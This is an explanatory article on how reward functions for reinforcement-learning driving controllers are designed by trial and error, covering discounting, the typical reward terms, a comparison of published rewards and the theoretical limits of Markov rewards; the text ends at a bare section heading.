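# Reward design for reinforcement-learning driving controllers, and why it is done by trial and error

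## What is a reward function, and what does it do in a driving controller?

A reward function is a rule that gives a learning system a number at every moment, positive for what its designers want and negative for what they do not want. It is central to reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. The software acts, receives the number, and over millions of attempts shifts towards whatever behaviour earns the largest total. Researchers have applied this method to driving controllers, the part of a self-driving car's software that decides how the car moves. They write the reward function, and the controller learns to drive from it in training, without programmed instructions for taking a junction or passing a cyclist.

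There is no accepted method for choosing the numbers in a reward function. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on the subject and found that designers also work by trial and error. They guess a reward, train a controller on it, watch the result and change the reward.

### The learning loop

Training divides a drive into short time steps, say a tenth of a second each. At every step the controller receives an observation, which is the information it has to act on. Some experiments use camera images, and others use a map-like picture. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a view from above that reaches 78 metres ahead, 50 behind and 64 to either side, and shows the road, lane markings, other cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. The simulator draws this view from its exact records, so the controller never has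 to recognise a person in a blurred image. The observation also includes a few numbers, such as the car's speed and the speed limit.

The controller then outputs an action, and the simulator advances the scene by one step. The car and the other vehicles move, and the traffic light may change. This produces a new state (the situation the car is now in), a new observation of that state, and the reward for the step just taken. The cycle repeats until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time, and one such run is called an episode.

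Training changes the policy, the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. In practice the policy is a neural network, and a small one by current standards; the network in *CaRL* has 2 million parameters. During training the policy outputs probabilities for the possible actions, and the car acts on a random draw from them. It therefore sometimes brakes a little later or steers a little wider than usual, and the rewards that follow show whether that was an improvement. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm for this job, collects a batch of driving, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected, and makes the better ones more probable while limiting how far any single update can move the policy. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes PPO in detail.

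*A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) distinguishes three levels at which a policy can act, which are behaviour planning, motion planning and control. In behaviour planning, the policy picks a manoeuvre, such as a change to the left lane, and other software carries it out. In motion planning, it produces a trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds, and a separate tracking program steers along it. In control, it sets the steering, throttle and brake itself, as the *CaRL* policy does. The more directly the policy controls the car, the more the reward has to cover. When conventional software carries out a lane change, that software determines how smooth it is, but a policy that sets the steering ten times a second may jerk the wheel back and forth unless a term in the reward penalises it.

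### Return and the discount factor

The learner does not chase the best reward at the next step. It maximises the return, the sum of the rewards over the rest of the drive, with later rewards usually counted less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the coming step, $r_2$ is the reward for the step after that, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Strictly speaking, the learner maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, because the same action can end well or badly depending on what other drivers do.

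Jaeger and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, as does Roach, the earlier controller they compare theirs with. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, or 7 seconds. A collision 30 seconds away counts for 5% of its full penalty, and a bonus of 100 for arriving a minute from now is worth 0.24. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in under a second, less time than a car needs to stop at ordinary town speeds.

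The choice of discount factor can reverse what the car does. Suppose a parked delivery van blocks the lane. The car receives a reward of 0.1 for every step of normal driving, a penalty of 0.2 for every step over the centre line, and nothing for standing still. Passing the van takes 30 steps, or three seconds, on the wrong side of the road, after which the car drives on indefinitely. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted penalties total 5.2 and the discounted rewards from the driving that follows total 7.4, so the policy with the higher return overtakes. With the same reward function and a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties total 1.9 and the rewards 0.04, so the car waits behind the van forever.

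Small recurring rewards and penalties are easy to underestimate. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.1 per step that never stops adds up to 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, as much as one immediate collision with a penalty of 10. (Over a 15-second drive it still comes to 7.8; at a discount factor of 0.9, even the endless penalty comes to just 1.) If a collision also ends the episode, a car that faces this penalty at every step and earns no positive reward does no worse by crashing at once than by driving on. Neither penalty looks wrong on its own, so a designer sees the problem only by adding them up over a whole drive.

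Even the length of the time step matters. If it is halved from 0.1 to 0.05 seconds and nothing else changes, a reward loses half its weight in 3.5 seconds instead of 7, and a per-step penalty is applied twice as often. For this reason, Knox and colleagues treat the discount factor, the time step and the conditions that end an episode as parts of the problem specification, alongside the reward function. They advise researchers to publish all of them and explain their choices.

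Discounting also gives the controller an incentive to finish sooner. *CaRL* relies on this, because its reward is based on the percentage of the route covered, 100 points in all, with no bonus for finishing sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and steps of a tenth of a second, 100 points spread evenly over a one-minute drive are worth about 16.6 at the start, compared with 8.3 for a two-minute drive.

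### Why the driving happens in a simulator

At the start of training, a policy drives more or less at random, and it has to make mistakes to learn from them. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) add that even one instrumented car takes a lot of money and staff, and that some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage. Training also takes a lot of driving. Their reinforcement-learning controller trained for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving at ten frames a second, and they called that limited data by the field's standards. The main *CaRL* run in the same simulator took 300 million samples, which at ten a second would be most of a year.

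*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) cites a few applications of reinforcement learning on real roads, but most of the evidence on driving rewards comes from simulation. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that transfer to real cars still needs to be demonstrated.

CARLA, one of the two simulators that matter most here, is an open-source 3D world that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017. It is built on a video-game engine and has towns, weather, pedestrians and traffic. It provides data on collisions, lane departures and the state of the traffic lights, which a reward function can use as inputs. Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA alone.

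nuPlan starts from recordings. Karnchanachari and colleagues collected 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and built a simulator that drops a controller into scenes from them, each 15 seconds long in the tests that Jaeger and colleagues ran. The controller normally supplies a trajectory, and a tracking program and a simple model of the car's motion turn it into movement. The surrounding cars either replay what they did in the recording, whatever the controller does, or follow a fixed car-following formula that lets them brake for it. That formula may flatter some entrants. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the formula-driven cars with learned ones and found that the advantage of hand-written planners did not carry over, while learned planners improved.

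### The score and the reward

Each simulator comes with a task metric, which researchers use to judge the trained controller. This metric often differs from the reward used in training.

CARLA's public leaderboard mainly reports route completion, which is the percentage of the route that the car covers, and the driving score, which is route completion multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines it as 1 / (1 + the sum of the infractions' weights). Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.7 and running a red light 0.4. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 / 2.1, or about 48.

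The previous formula in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by a fixed fraction for each infraction, so a car could score higher by stopping early. For example, suppose a car commits ten infractions evenly spaced along a route, and the fraction is 0.65, which Jaeger and colleagues use as the median. The car scores 1.3 if it finishes the route, but 8.5 if it stops after a fifth of it, with two infractions. The organisers noticed entrants looking for the best moment to stop and changed the formula in March 2025. Under the new formula, with a weight of 0.7 per infraction, the same car scores 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping early. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and those in *CaRL* follow the older rule.

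nuPlan combines its measurements differently. Karnchanachari and colleagues take a weighted average of four: time to collision (the margin before the car would hit something) and progress with a weight of 5 each, compliance with the speed limit with 4, and comfort with 2. They multiply the result by factors for graver matters, among them collisions that are the car's fault and leaving the drivable area, and these can bring it down to zero. A flawless but thoroughly uncomfortable drive would keep 14/16 of the marks. One that ends off the road keeps none.

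A controller could be trained on the task metric itself, but a driving score arrives only once, at the end of the drive. Researchers call a reward sparse when it comes only at rare events such as arrival or a collision, and dense when it comes at nearly every step. Sparse rewards slow learning. A policy that steers at random almost never reaches a destination a kilometre away, so nearly all its early episodes look equally bad, and when one does succeed, nothing shows which of its several hundred steps deserved the credit. Knox and colleagues point out that much of a drive's value comes at its end, minutes or even hours after the decisions that produced it.

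A dense reward gives the learner immediate feedback. It can still measure the outcome, for example by rewarding each metre of progress along the route. More often it also rewards behaviour that the designer expects to lead to the outcome, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or holding a certain speed. Two standard textbooks advise against this. Knox and colleagues quote Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who recommend in their general textbook on artificial intelligence that the performance measure be based on "what one actually wants to be achieved" and not on how the designer thinks the agent should act. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the standard text on reinforcement learning, give the same advice in almost the same words. They suggest putting knowledge about how to behave into the initial policy or the initial estimates of future return.

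For a car, the advice means rewarding safe arrival and leaving lane position to the policy. A seemingly harmless penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues still found such hints in most of the driving rewards they reviewed, and they attribute the temptation to add them partly to the long wait for the reward that matters.

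## What do designers reward and penalise, and with what numbers?

Most driving rewards are sums of several terms, each for a different aspect of driving. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the terms in published work into four families: safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. They left out a few terms that only serve training, such as a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions.

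Designers use some terms far more than others. In their review of CARLA research, Delavari and colleagues list the papers that use each term. Counting the entries gives these figures, out of around 100 papers:

| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | hitting anything | 72 |
| Speed control | keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Lane deviation | distance from the lane centre or the planned path | 38 |
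| Heading | angle between the car and the lane | 31 |
| Goal | arriving | 26 |
| Steering | large or abrupt steering movements | 21 |
| Travel | distance covered towards the destination | 14 |
| Infraction | running a red light, ignoring a stop sign | 7 |
| Jerk | sudden changes in acceleration or steering | 4 |

More papers reward the car for staying near the middle of the lane than for reaching its destination. Roughly a quarter of the papers have no collision term. Some of those end the episode at a collision instead, so the car loses the rewards it would have earned by driving on.

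### Safety

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} -x & \text{if there is a collision} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The designer picks $x$ by hand, and how severe it is depends on the other rewards. A penalty of 100 is heavy if good driving earns 0.1 per step and light if it earns 60. A single penalty is also the same for a scraped bumper in a car park as for a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, so some designers set several. In *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), one of ten controllers whose rewards Knox and colleagues documented in detail, the penalty is 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting a tree or a pole. Others base the penalty on the damage the simulator calculates, though Abouelazm and colleagues point out that this figure is extremely difficult to obtain on a real road.

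A fixed penalty also gives the car no reason to brake once a crash has become unavoidable. A penalty that grows with the square of the speed does:

$$r_{\text{safety}} = -x\,(v^2 + 0.5)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed at the moment of impact. *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), a controller for driving through crowds, uses this formula with $x = 1000$ and speed in metres per second. The penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 25,500 at 5 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s. Because of the 0.5, even the slowest contact is penalised by at least 500. But the formula contains only the car's own speed, so running into the back of a lorry moving almost as fast would be penalised as heavily as hitting a wall at the same speed.

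All these penalties are zero until the moment of contact. A car that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres receives the same reward as one that leaves two metres, and the policy learns about danger only from actual crashes. A penalty based on time to collision gives earlier feedback. Time to collision (TTC) is the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has 2 seconds left. The penalty applies below some threshold $t$:

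$$r_{\text{safety}} = \begin{cases} -1/\text{TTC} & \text{if } \text{TTC} < t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 3 seconds, the car loses 0.5 per step when the time to collision is 2 seconds and 2 per step when it is half a second. This term doesn't penalise tailgating. A car that follows three metres behind another at the same speed isn't closing the gap, so its time to collision is infinite and it gets no penalty, even though it couldn't stop in time if the car in front braked. A penalty on short headway, the time the car would need to reach the present position of the car in front, would cover this case. Abouelazm and colleagues still prefer time to collision, because a short headway is not always an emergency. They recommend combining a running penalty for risk with a collision penalty that depends on the severity and on who was hit. This is rare in CARLA research,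 where Delavari and colleagues cite only two papers that penalise a short time to collision.

Designers can't copy a definition of safe driving from an industry standard either. Abouelazm and colleagues looked at ISO 26262 and SOTIF, the main safety standards for vehicle electronics and driving functions, and found no definition that a reward function could use.

### Progress

A progress term can be as simple as a bonus for arriving. Designers often add a small penalty for every step to encourage faster arrival, or give part of the bonus at milestones. Because the bonus is sparse, most designers prefer a term that rewards progress at every step.

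The obvious candidates are speed and distance travelled, but a car can earn both by driving away from its destination or circling the block. Rewarding a shrinking straight-line distance to the destination stops that and creates a new problem, because the road to a bridge may first lead away from the place on the other bank. The remaining distance along the route, $d$, avoids both:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = k\,(d_{t-1} - d_t)$$

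Abouelazm and colleagues consider this the most suitable version, and *CaRL* rewards a similar measure, the percentage of the route completed. This version still gives no reward for waiting, whether the car has stopped at a red light or for no reason. All rewards of this kind conflict with safety, because a car must move to arrive and takes on risk as soon as it moves.

The most popular progress term rewards the car for matching a target speed $v^*$:

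$$r_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|v - v^*|}{v_{\max}}$$

Designers usually set the target speed to the speed limit. A car in a queue then loses reward for keeping its distance, and a car in heavy rain loses reward for slowing down. Toromanoff and colleagues (2020), who trained a controller to drive through CARLA's towns from camera images, lowered the target speed whenever a red light or an obstacle required it. They took the information about lights and obstacles from the simulator, and the car does not have it in testing. Knox and colleagues say that this reward comes close to supervised teaching, because the designers have already worked out how fast the car should go in each situation.

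A target speed can also discourage a useful manoeuvre. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) give a speed reward of 1 at 15 m/s, 0.2 at 12.5 m/s and nothing at 5 m/s or below. Above 15 m/s the reward drops even faster, to about 0.02 at 17 m/s. In their motorway test, two slow vehicles block the car's way. The safe way out is to fall back, change lanes behind the second vehicle and overtake, but falling back lowers the reward at every step until the car is past. They had found in earlier work that learners in such traffic tend to keep following the slow vehicles. To teach the manoeuvre, they wrote a simple rule-based controller that demonstrates it.

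Some designers reward overtaking directly. In one highway reward from Knox and colleagues' appendix, the car gains 0.5 for every vehicle it passes and loses 0.25 for every lane change, so weaving through traffic earns a net 0.25 per vehicle if each pass takes one lane change. A collision subtracts 10, which equals the bonus for 20 overtakes.

### Comfort

Passengers notice acceleration, and they notice jerk even more. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and it is what throws people forward when a driver stamps on the brake. A typical comfort term subtracts an amount in proportion to the jerk, to the acceleration or to the square of the steering angle:

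$$r_{\text{comfort}} = -w_j\,|j| - w_a\,|a| - w_\theta\,\theta^2$$

Few designers use all of these. Abouelazm and colleagues found no reward that covered acceleration, jerk and right of way as a fuller definition of comfort would require, and they list nine papers with no comfort term. The existing industry standard helps little because it measures vibrations in the passenger's spine and depends on age and height.

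The usual terms penalise some movements that good driving needs. A penalty for hard braking also applies when the car brakes for a child who runs into the road. *LeTS-Drive* gives a penalty of 0.1 for any step in which the car speeds up or slows down, so easing off gently is penalised as much as an emergency stop. A penalty on the steering angle applies on every bend, even if the car takes it smoothly. A penalty on the change in steering angle from one step to the next would target jerky steering directly.

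Many comfort terms are also too small to have much influence. *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) subtracts half the square of the steering angle in radians. An angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, reduces the reward by 0.005 per step, while driving at the best speed adds 5. In the reward by Zhang and colleagues, the sharpest steering available subtracts 0.002 per step, compared with a reward of 0.97 for ideal driving. Penalties this small can decide between two actions that are otherwise equally good, but they won't make a car slow down for a smoother ride.

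### Traffic rules

Most rule terms concern staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit. Delavari and colleagues class lane-keeping under safety, so the rule and safety families overlap. Abouelazm and colleagues cite only one paper that rewards giving way correctly. The original CARLA reward by Dosovitskiy and colleagues has no term for red lights, so a car can run them without penalty as long as it hits nothing. *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, another work in Knox and colleagues' appendix, subtracts 10 for running a red light and 50 for a collision or for running out of time.

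No paper in the 2024 review treats the speed limit as firm. Designers penalise speeding according to how far the car exceeds the limit, and whether the penalty deters speeding depends on how much the rest of the reward function gives for speed. Suppose the function gives 1 per metre travelled and subtracts 0.05 per step for every metre per second over the limit. In a step of 0.1 seconds, an extra 1 m/s takes the car 0.1 metres further and adds 0.1 to the reward. Each 1 m/s over the limit therefore adds a net 0.05 per step, so the car gains more the faster it goes. A penalty of 0.15 would outweigh the gain and keep the car to the limit.

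A rule term also depends on when the car pays. Dosovitskiy and colleagues penalise overlap with the sidewalk as follows, where $s$ is the share of the car that is on it:

$$r_{\text{sidewalk}} = -2\,(s_t - s_{t-1})$$

The car loses 2 when it moves fully onto the sidewalk and gets 2 back when it leaves. While it stays there, $s$ does not change, so driving a whole block on the sidewalk adds no further penalty. The opposite-lane term works the same way. *CIRL* instead subtracts 100 at every step while the car overlaps the sidewalk or the opposite lane, or 1,000 per second.

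Abouelazm and colleagues also found no way to suspend a rule when there is good reason to break it, for example when a driver crosses a solid line to get round a broken-down van.

### How designers combine the terms

Abouelazm and colleagues cite 13 papers that simply add the terms up and nine that first multiply each term by a weight tuned by hand:

$$r = w_1 r_{\text{safety}} + w_2 r_{\text{progress}} + w_3 r_{\text{comfort}} + w_4 r_{\text{rules}}$$

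They object that the plain sum gives safety the same weight as progress. This is true of the formula but not of the rewards, because designers can put weights inside the terms. *LeTS-Drive*, which they list as a plain sum, has a factor of 1,000 in its collision penalty. The learner receives the same total as it would if that factor were written in front of the term.

Weights are easy to misread for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues use 1.5 for speed and 0.05 each for lane-centring and steering. Their speed and lane terms both run from 0 to 1, so speed counts 30 times as much as lane position. The CARLA reward has weights of 1,000, 0.05, 0.00002, 2 and 2, for terms measured in kilometres, kilometres per hour, units of damage and, for the last two, shares of the car's area. Comparing the priorities in that reward requires working out how large each term gets on an actual drive.

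Any such sum sets exchange rates between objectives. If a metre of progress adds 1 to the reward and a collision subtracts 40, 40 metres of progress make up for a collision. Only a different structure, such as a ranking of the objectives, prevents such trades.

Some designers switch between formulas to suit the situation. Zhang and colleagues use their weighted average in normal driving and replace it with −10 when the car crashes, leaves the road or comes to a dangerous stop. *CIRL* penalises steering to the left only when the car has been told to turn right. Switching works well in simple settings, but more varied roads require more conditions, and an expert has to write each one. Abouelazm and colleagues suggest reward machines as a more orderly version. The designer divides a task into stages, such as approaching a junction, waiting and crossing, gives each stage its own reward, and specifies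 what moves the car from one stage to the next. In 2024 they knew of no one who had built such a mechanism for switching between driving situations.

### Seven rewards and the price of a collision

The first five rewards in the table below date from 2017 to 2020, early in the field. Their details are unusually complete because Knox and colleagues wrote to the designers for whatever the papers had left out. The five are the CARLA reward, the *LeTS-Drive* reward, the rewards by Chen and Toromanoff, and the reward from *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2018), which is about crossing junctions with a blocked view. The last two rewards in the table are recent. Zhang and colleagues trained their car on a simulated motorway, and Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the MetaDrive simulator in *Kinematics-Aware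 Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*.

The last column converts the collision penalty into what the same reward pays for driving or charges for delay, without discounting.

| Reward | Progress and time | Other terms | Collision | One collision equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017 | +1 per metre of route; +0.05 per km/h gained | −2 for moving fully onto the sidewalk; −2 for the opposite lane | −0.00002 per unit of damage | 0.02 mm to about 40 m of progress, depending on the unit |
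| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −0.01 per 0.2 s step; +1 on arrival | none | −10 | 200 s of delay |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | up to +5 per 0.1 s, at 5 m/s; −0.1 per 0.1 s | −0.5 × steering angle²; −1 for leaving the lane | −10 | 0.2 s of driving, or 1 m |
| *LeTS-Drive*, 2019 | −0.1 per 0.1 s step | −0.1 per step with any acceleration | −1000 × (speed² + 0.5) | at least 500 s of delay |
| Toromanoff and colleagues, 2020 | up to +1 per 0.1 s step, at the target speed | up to −0.5 for lane position; up to −0.5 for heading | −1 | 0.1 s of driving, or 0.8 m at 30 km/h |
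| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | up to +0.94 per step, at 15 m/s | up to +0.03 for lane position; up to −0.002 for steering | −10, replacing all other terms | about 10 steps of ideal driving |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | +1 per metre; up to +0.1 per step for speed | minus the lane offset as a share of lane width | −40 | 40 m of progress |

The 0.00002 in the first row is hard to interpret because Dosovitskiy and colleagues give no unit or range for collision damage. They define the sidewalk and opposite-lane terms as shares between 0 and 1, and Knox and colleagues assumed that collision damage has the same range. If so, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress.

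This interpretation is doubtful. The CARLA paper describes the simulator's collision measurement as "cumulative impact", and CARLA's *Measurements*, a documentation page for a later release, defines it as the accumulated impulse in kilogram-metres per second. In those units, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 50 km/h and stops instantly would register about 20,800 and receive a penalty of 0.4, equivalent to 40 centimetres of progress. The actual penalty may have been 100 times larger. CARLA's measurements have been in SI units only since version 0.8.0, and the 0.8 series came out after the paper; CARLA (2018) published a benchmark for version 0.8.2 in April of that year. CARLA's game engine works in centimetres. If the original measurement did too, the penalty for the same crash was equivalent to about 42 metres of progress, close to the penalty that Li and colleagues set nine years later.

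The controller hit another car every 0.58 km and a fixed object every 0.42 km in the town and weather it had trained in. CARLA measured even shorter distances in 2018, 0.24 and 0.20 km. A low collision penalty would explain these results, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues offer other explanations, including the difficulty of the task and the lack of a thorough search for good training settings.

In three of their four test conditions, this controller drove further between collisions with pedestrians than either rival system, and they suggest that the large penalty for such collisions may be the reason. But the printed formula has no separate penalty for hitting pedestrians. If the damage reading was an impulse, hitting a pedestrian would have been penalised less than hitting a car, because a pedestrian weighs so much less. Either the reward differed from the printed formula or the controller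 avoided pedestrians for another reason.

The other rewards differ by a factor of thousands in how heavily they penalise a collision. For Toromanoff and colleagues, the penalty equals the reward for a tenth of a second of good driving. *LeTS-Drive* penalises a collision at the lowest speed as much as 500 seconds of delay, and a collision at 1.35 m/s, the controller's average speed in its tests, as much as 39 minutes of delay.

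Discounting changes how much delay it takes to outweigh a collision. Isele and colleagues penalise each step of delay by 0.01 and a collision by 10. Without discounting, 200 seconds of delay would equal a collision, but with their discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for an endless wait totals only 1, so no amount of delay can outweigh a collision. *LeTS-Drive* does not discount, so its delay penalties add up without limit and a long enough wait is penalised more than a collision.

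Ending the episode at a crash also takes away the reward the car would have earned later, which can be a bigger loss than the penalty. With the reward by Toromanoff and colleagues, a car that drives perfectly earns 1 per step, which at a discount factor of 0.99 is worth 100 over an endless drive. Losing that is a hundred times worse than the stated penalty of 1. A poor policy that earns only 0.05 per step loses just 5, so the car loses the least by crashing at the start of training, when it crashes most. Zhang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.8, at which even endless perfect driving is worth only 4.8, so most of the deterrent in their reward comes from the penalty of 10.

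## Why can the numbers not be worked out in advance?

The designers of the rewards in the last table could not look up the right penalty for a collision. Knox and colleagues see four obstacles to calculating one. Driving has many outcomes, measured in different units. Many parties have a stake in those outcomes. No accepted test shows which of two reward functions is better. Finally, most of a trip's value comes at its end, so any reward along the way involves a guess about how much each moment contributed.

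### Outcomes, stakeholders and the missing test

Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience, and effects on everything outside the car, from cyclists to the climate. A designer has to find a measure for each and then a rule that turns the eight measurements into one number.

Regulators' measures are too narrow to copy. California's motor vehicle department, for example, collects miles per disengagement, the distance a test car covers between times when the safety driver takes over or the autonomous mode switches off. This measure covers at most two of the eight outcomes, and it depends on the safety driver as well as the car. A nervous safety driver who takes over early lowers miles per disengagement and, by preventing crashes, raises miles per collision.

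The stakeholders include passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and people who live along the road. A passenger who is late for a flight and a parent walking a child to school would weigh speed against caution differently. Driving culture also varies by region. Knox and colleagues conclude that ideal reward design might require many reward functions, or a single one that takes local context as an input. Either way, someone must first decide how much each party's interests count in each place.

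As of 2022, Knox and colleagues had found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves the people it affects. Designers usually judge a reward by watching what a controller trained on it does. A direct test would need a standard of good driving to compare the reward with, and a designer who could write that standard as a formula could use it as the reward. Comparisons that nearly everyone agrees on, such as that a crash is worse than staying parked, rule out some reward functions but leave a great many others.

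### Defining progress, lawfulness and a good ride

Knox and colleagues tried to define three of the outcomes themselves. The obvious measure of progress is the share of the route covered in each step, which adds up to 1 over a completed trip. *CaRL* uses almost the same measure, multiplied by 100.

A taxi service that always stops exactly halfway earns 0.5 per trip on average, and so does one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather commute with the second, which at least leaves passengers at home when it cancels.

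With discounting, a service that stops halfway through every trip even scores higher than one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. In the earlier *CaRL* example, the completed one-minute trip was worth 16.6 at the start. A trip that stops halfway is worth 15.8, because the rewards it misses were the most heavily discounted. Cancelling half the trips lowers the average to 8.3 per trip.

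A car that can finish its trip won't learn to stop halfway, since driving on earns more. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't be sure of finishing, for example when deciding whether to set out in heavy snow and risk getting stuck. A bonus for arrival would correct the ranking, but the designer would have to guess its size, because the right size depends on what the passenger needs, which is information the car rarely has. Knox and colleagues give the example of a trip to a drugstore, where being dropped off short of the door is a nuisance for someone who wants a snack and much worse for someone who urgently needs medicine.

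Legal penalties are hard to turn into a single number for lawfulness, because they come as fines, hours lost to police and courts, and sometimes prison, with no obvious conversion between them. They also leave out the harm to other people. If the designer adds that harm, some of it may already be in the collision term and would then be counted twice. Somebody would also have to encode the traffic law of every region.

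Knox and colleagues considered measuring passengers' experience with a satisfaction survey after each ride, but surveys are a nuisance and people report their own feelings unreliably. Repeat bookings might be better evidence, but they come days later and also depend on things like the fare. It is also unclear what the score should cover, since a passenger can be frightened when the car brakes later than expected, even if the car had already detected the obstacle and nobody was in danger.

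Even if each measure is good, adding them up may be wrong. If success means arriving without a collision, both conditions must hold, and no amount of progress should compensate for a crash.

### What expected-utility theory supplies

A standard way to put a number on being dropped off halfway is to give staying at home a value of 0 and arriving a value of 1, then ask the passenger to choose between two taxis. One always stops halfway, and the other completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise never comes. If the passenger finds the two equally good at $p = 0.2$, being dropped off halfway is worth 0.2.

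John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when such numbers exist. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the four conditions that a person's preferences between uncertain outcomes must meet:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
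- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when the same third possibility is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four hold, each outcome can be given a number so that the option with the higher average is always preferred. The preferences determine these numbers except for their zero point and unit.

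The theorem turns preferences into numbers only after someone has supplied the preferences. The 0.2 came from the passenger, and another passenger could answer 0.6 and be just as consistent. The theorem also doesn't show how to combine several people's numbers. Multiplying all of one passenger's values by 1,000 changes none of that passenger's choices, but it changes the result when a designer adds those values to a pedestrian's.

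Completeness, the assumption that a designer can rank any two outcomes or call them equal, is also demanding. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values. A designer who has no idea how many minutes of delay would be as bad as frightening one cyclist is not indifferent between the two, but has no preference to convert into a number.

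### What a reward function cannot express

Reinforcement learning adds a further condition, because its rewards arrive step by step. Most reward functions are Markov, which means that each reward depends only on the current situation and action and not on what happened earlier. Bowling and colleagues proved that a goal can take this form only if the value of a drive satisfies

$$u(\text{step, then rest}) = r(\text{step}) + \gamma(\text{step}) \, u(\text{rest})$$

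where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. In terms of preferences, this is a fifth condition. Adding the same first step to two possible continuations may shrink the difference between them, but it must not enlarge or reverse it.

Suppose passengers find two hard brakes five times as bad as one. If each hard brake subtracts 1 from the reward, the formula makes two at most twice as bad as one. The designer can fix this by adding a count of earlier hard brakes to the situation, so that the second brake can have a larger penalty.

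In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. One of their abstract examples can be translated to a bus that circles a loop with two narrow points, where it can either give way or go first. The operator accepts a bus that always gives way or one that always goes first, but not one that mixes the two, because other drivers couldn't predict it. If both accepted policies earn the maximum return, then giving way and going first must be equally good at each narrow point, so a bus that mixes them also earns the maximum. Adding the bus's previous choice to the state would solve the problem.

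Abel and colleagues also examined how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in tiny worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the proofs by Abel and colleagues are counterexamples and don't show exactly which tasks have no suitable reward. Bowling and colleagues give exact conditions, for goals stated as preferences between histories.

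Adding memory does not make every goal expressible as a reward function. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service that draws at most one complaint per 100 trips. A steady driving style takes 20 minutes per trip and draws 0.5 complaints per 100, while a brisk one takes 15 minutes and draws 1.5, so the firm chooses the steady style. Now suppose a slow shuttle that never draws a complaint handles half of the trips. The brisk style then brings the overall rate to only 0.75, so the firm switches to it. This reversal violates independence, and no ordinary reward function can reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues use a different example to show that goals with a limit on an average can violate both independence and continuity.

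Abel and colleagues wrote algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists and report when none does. These algorithms need a complete description of a finite world and a statement of which policies are acceptable or how to rank behaviour. The designer of a driving controller has neither. A reward found for one world may also fail in another, which is a problem for a car that has to drive in more than one city. Sometimes no single reward works in two worlds, even though each has one of its own.

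These theorems explain little of what is wrong with the rewards in the last table. A Markov reward can express a collision penalty of any size, so the designers could have chosen a much larger one, but they had difficulty knowing how large to make it.

### Pricing everything in money

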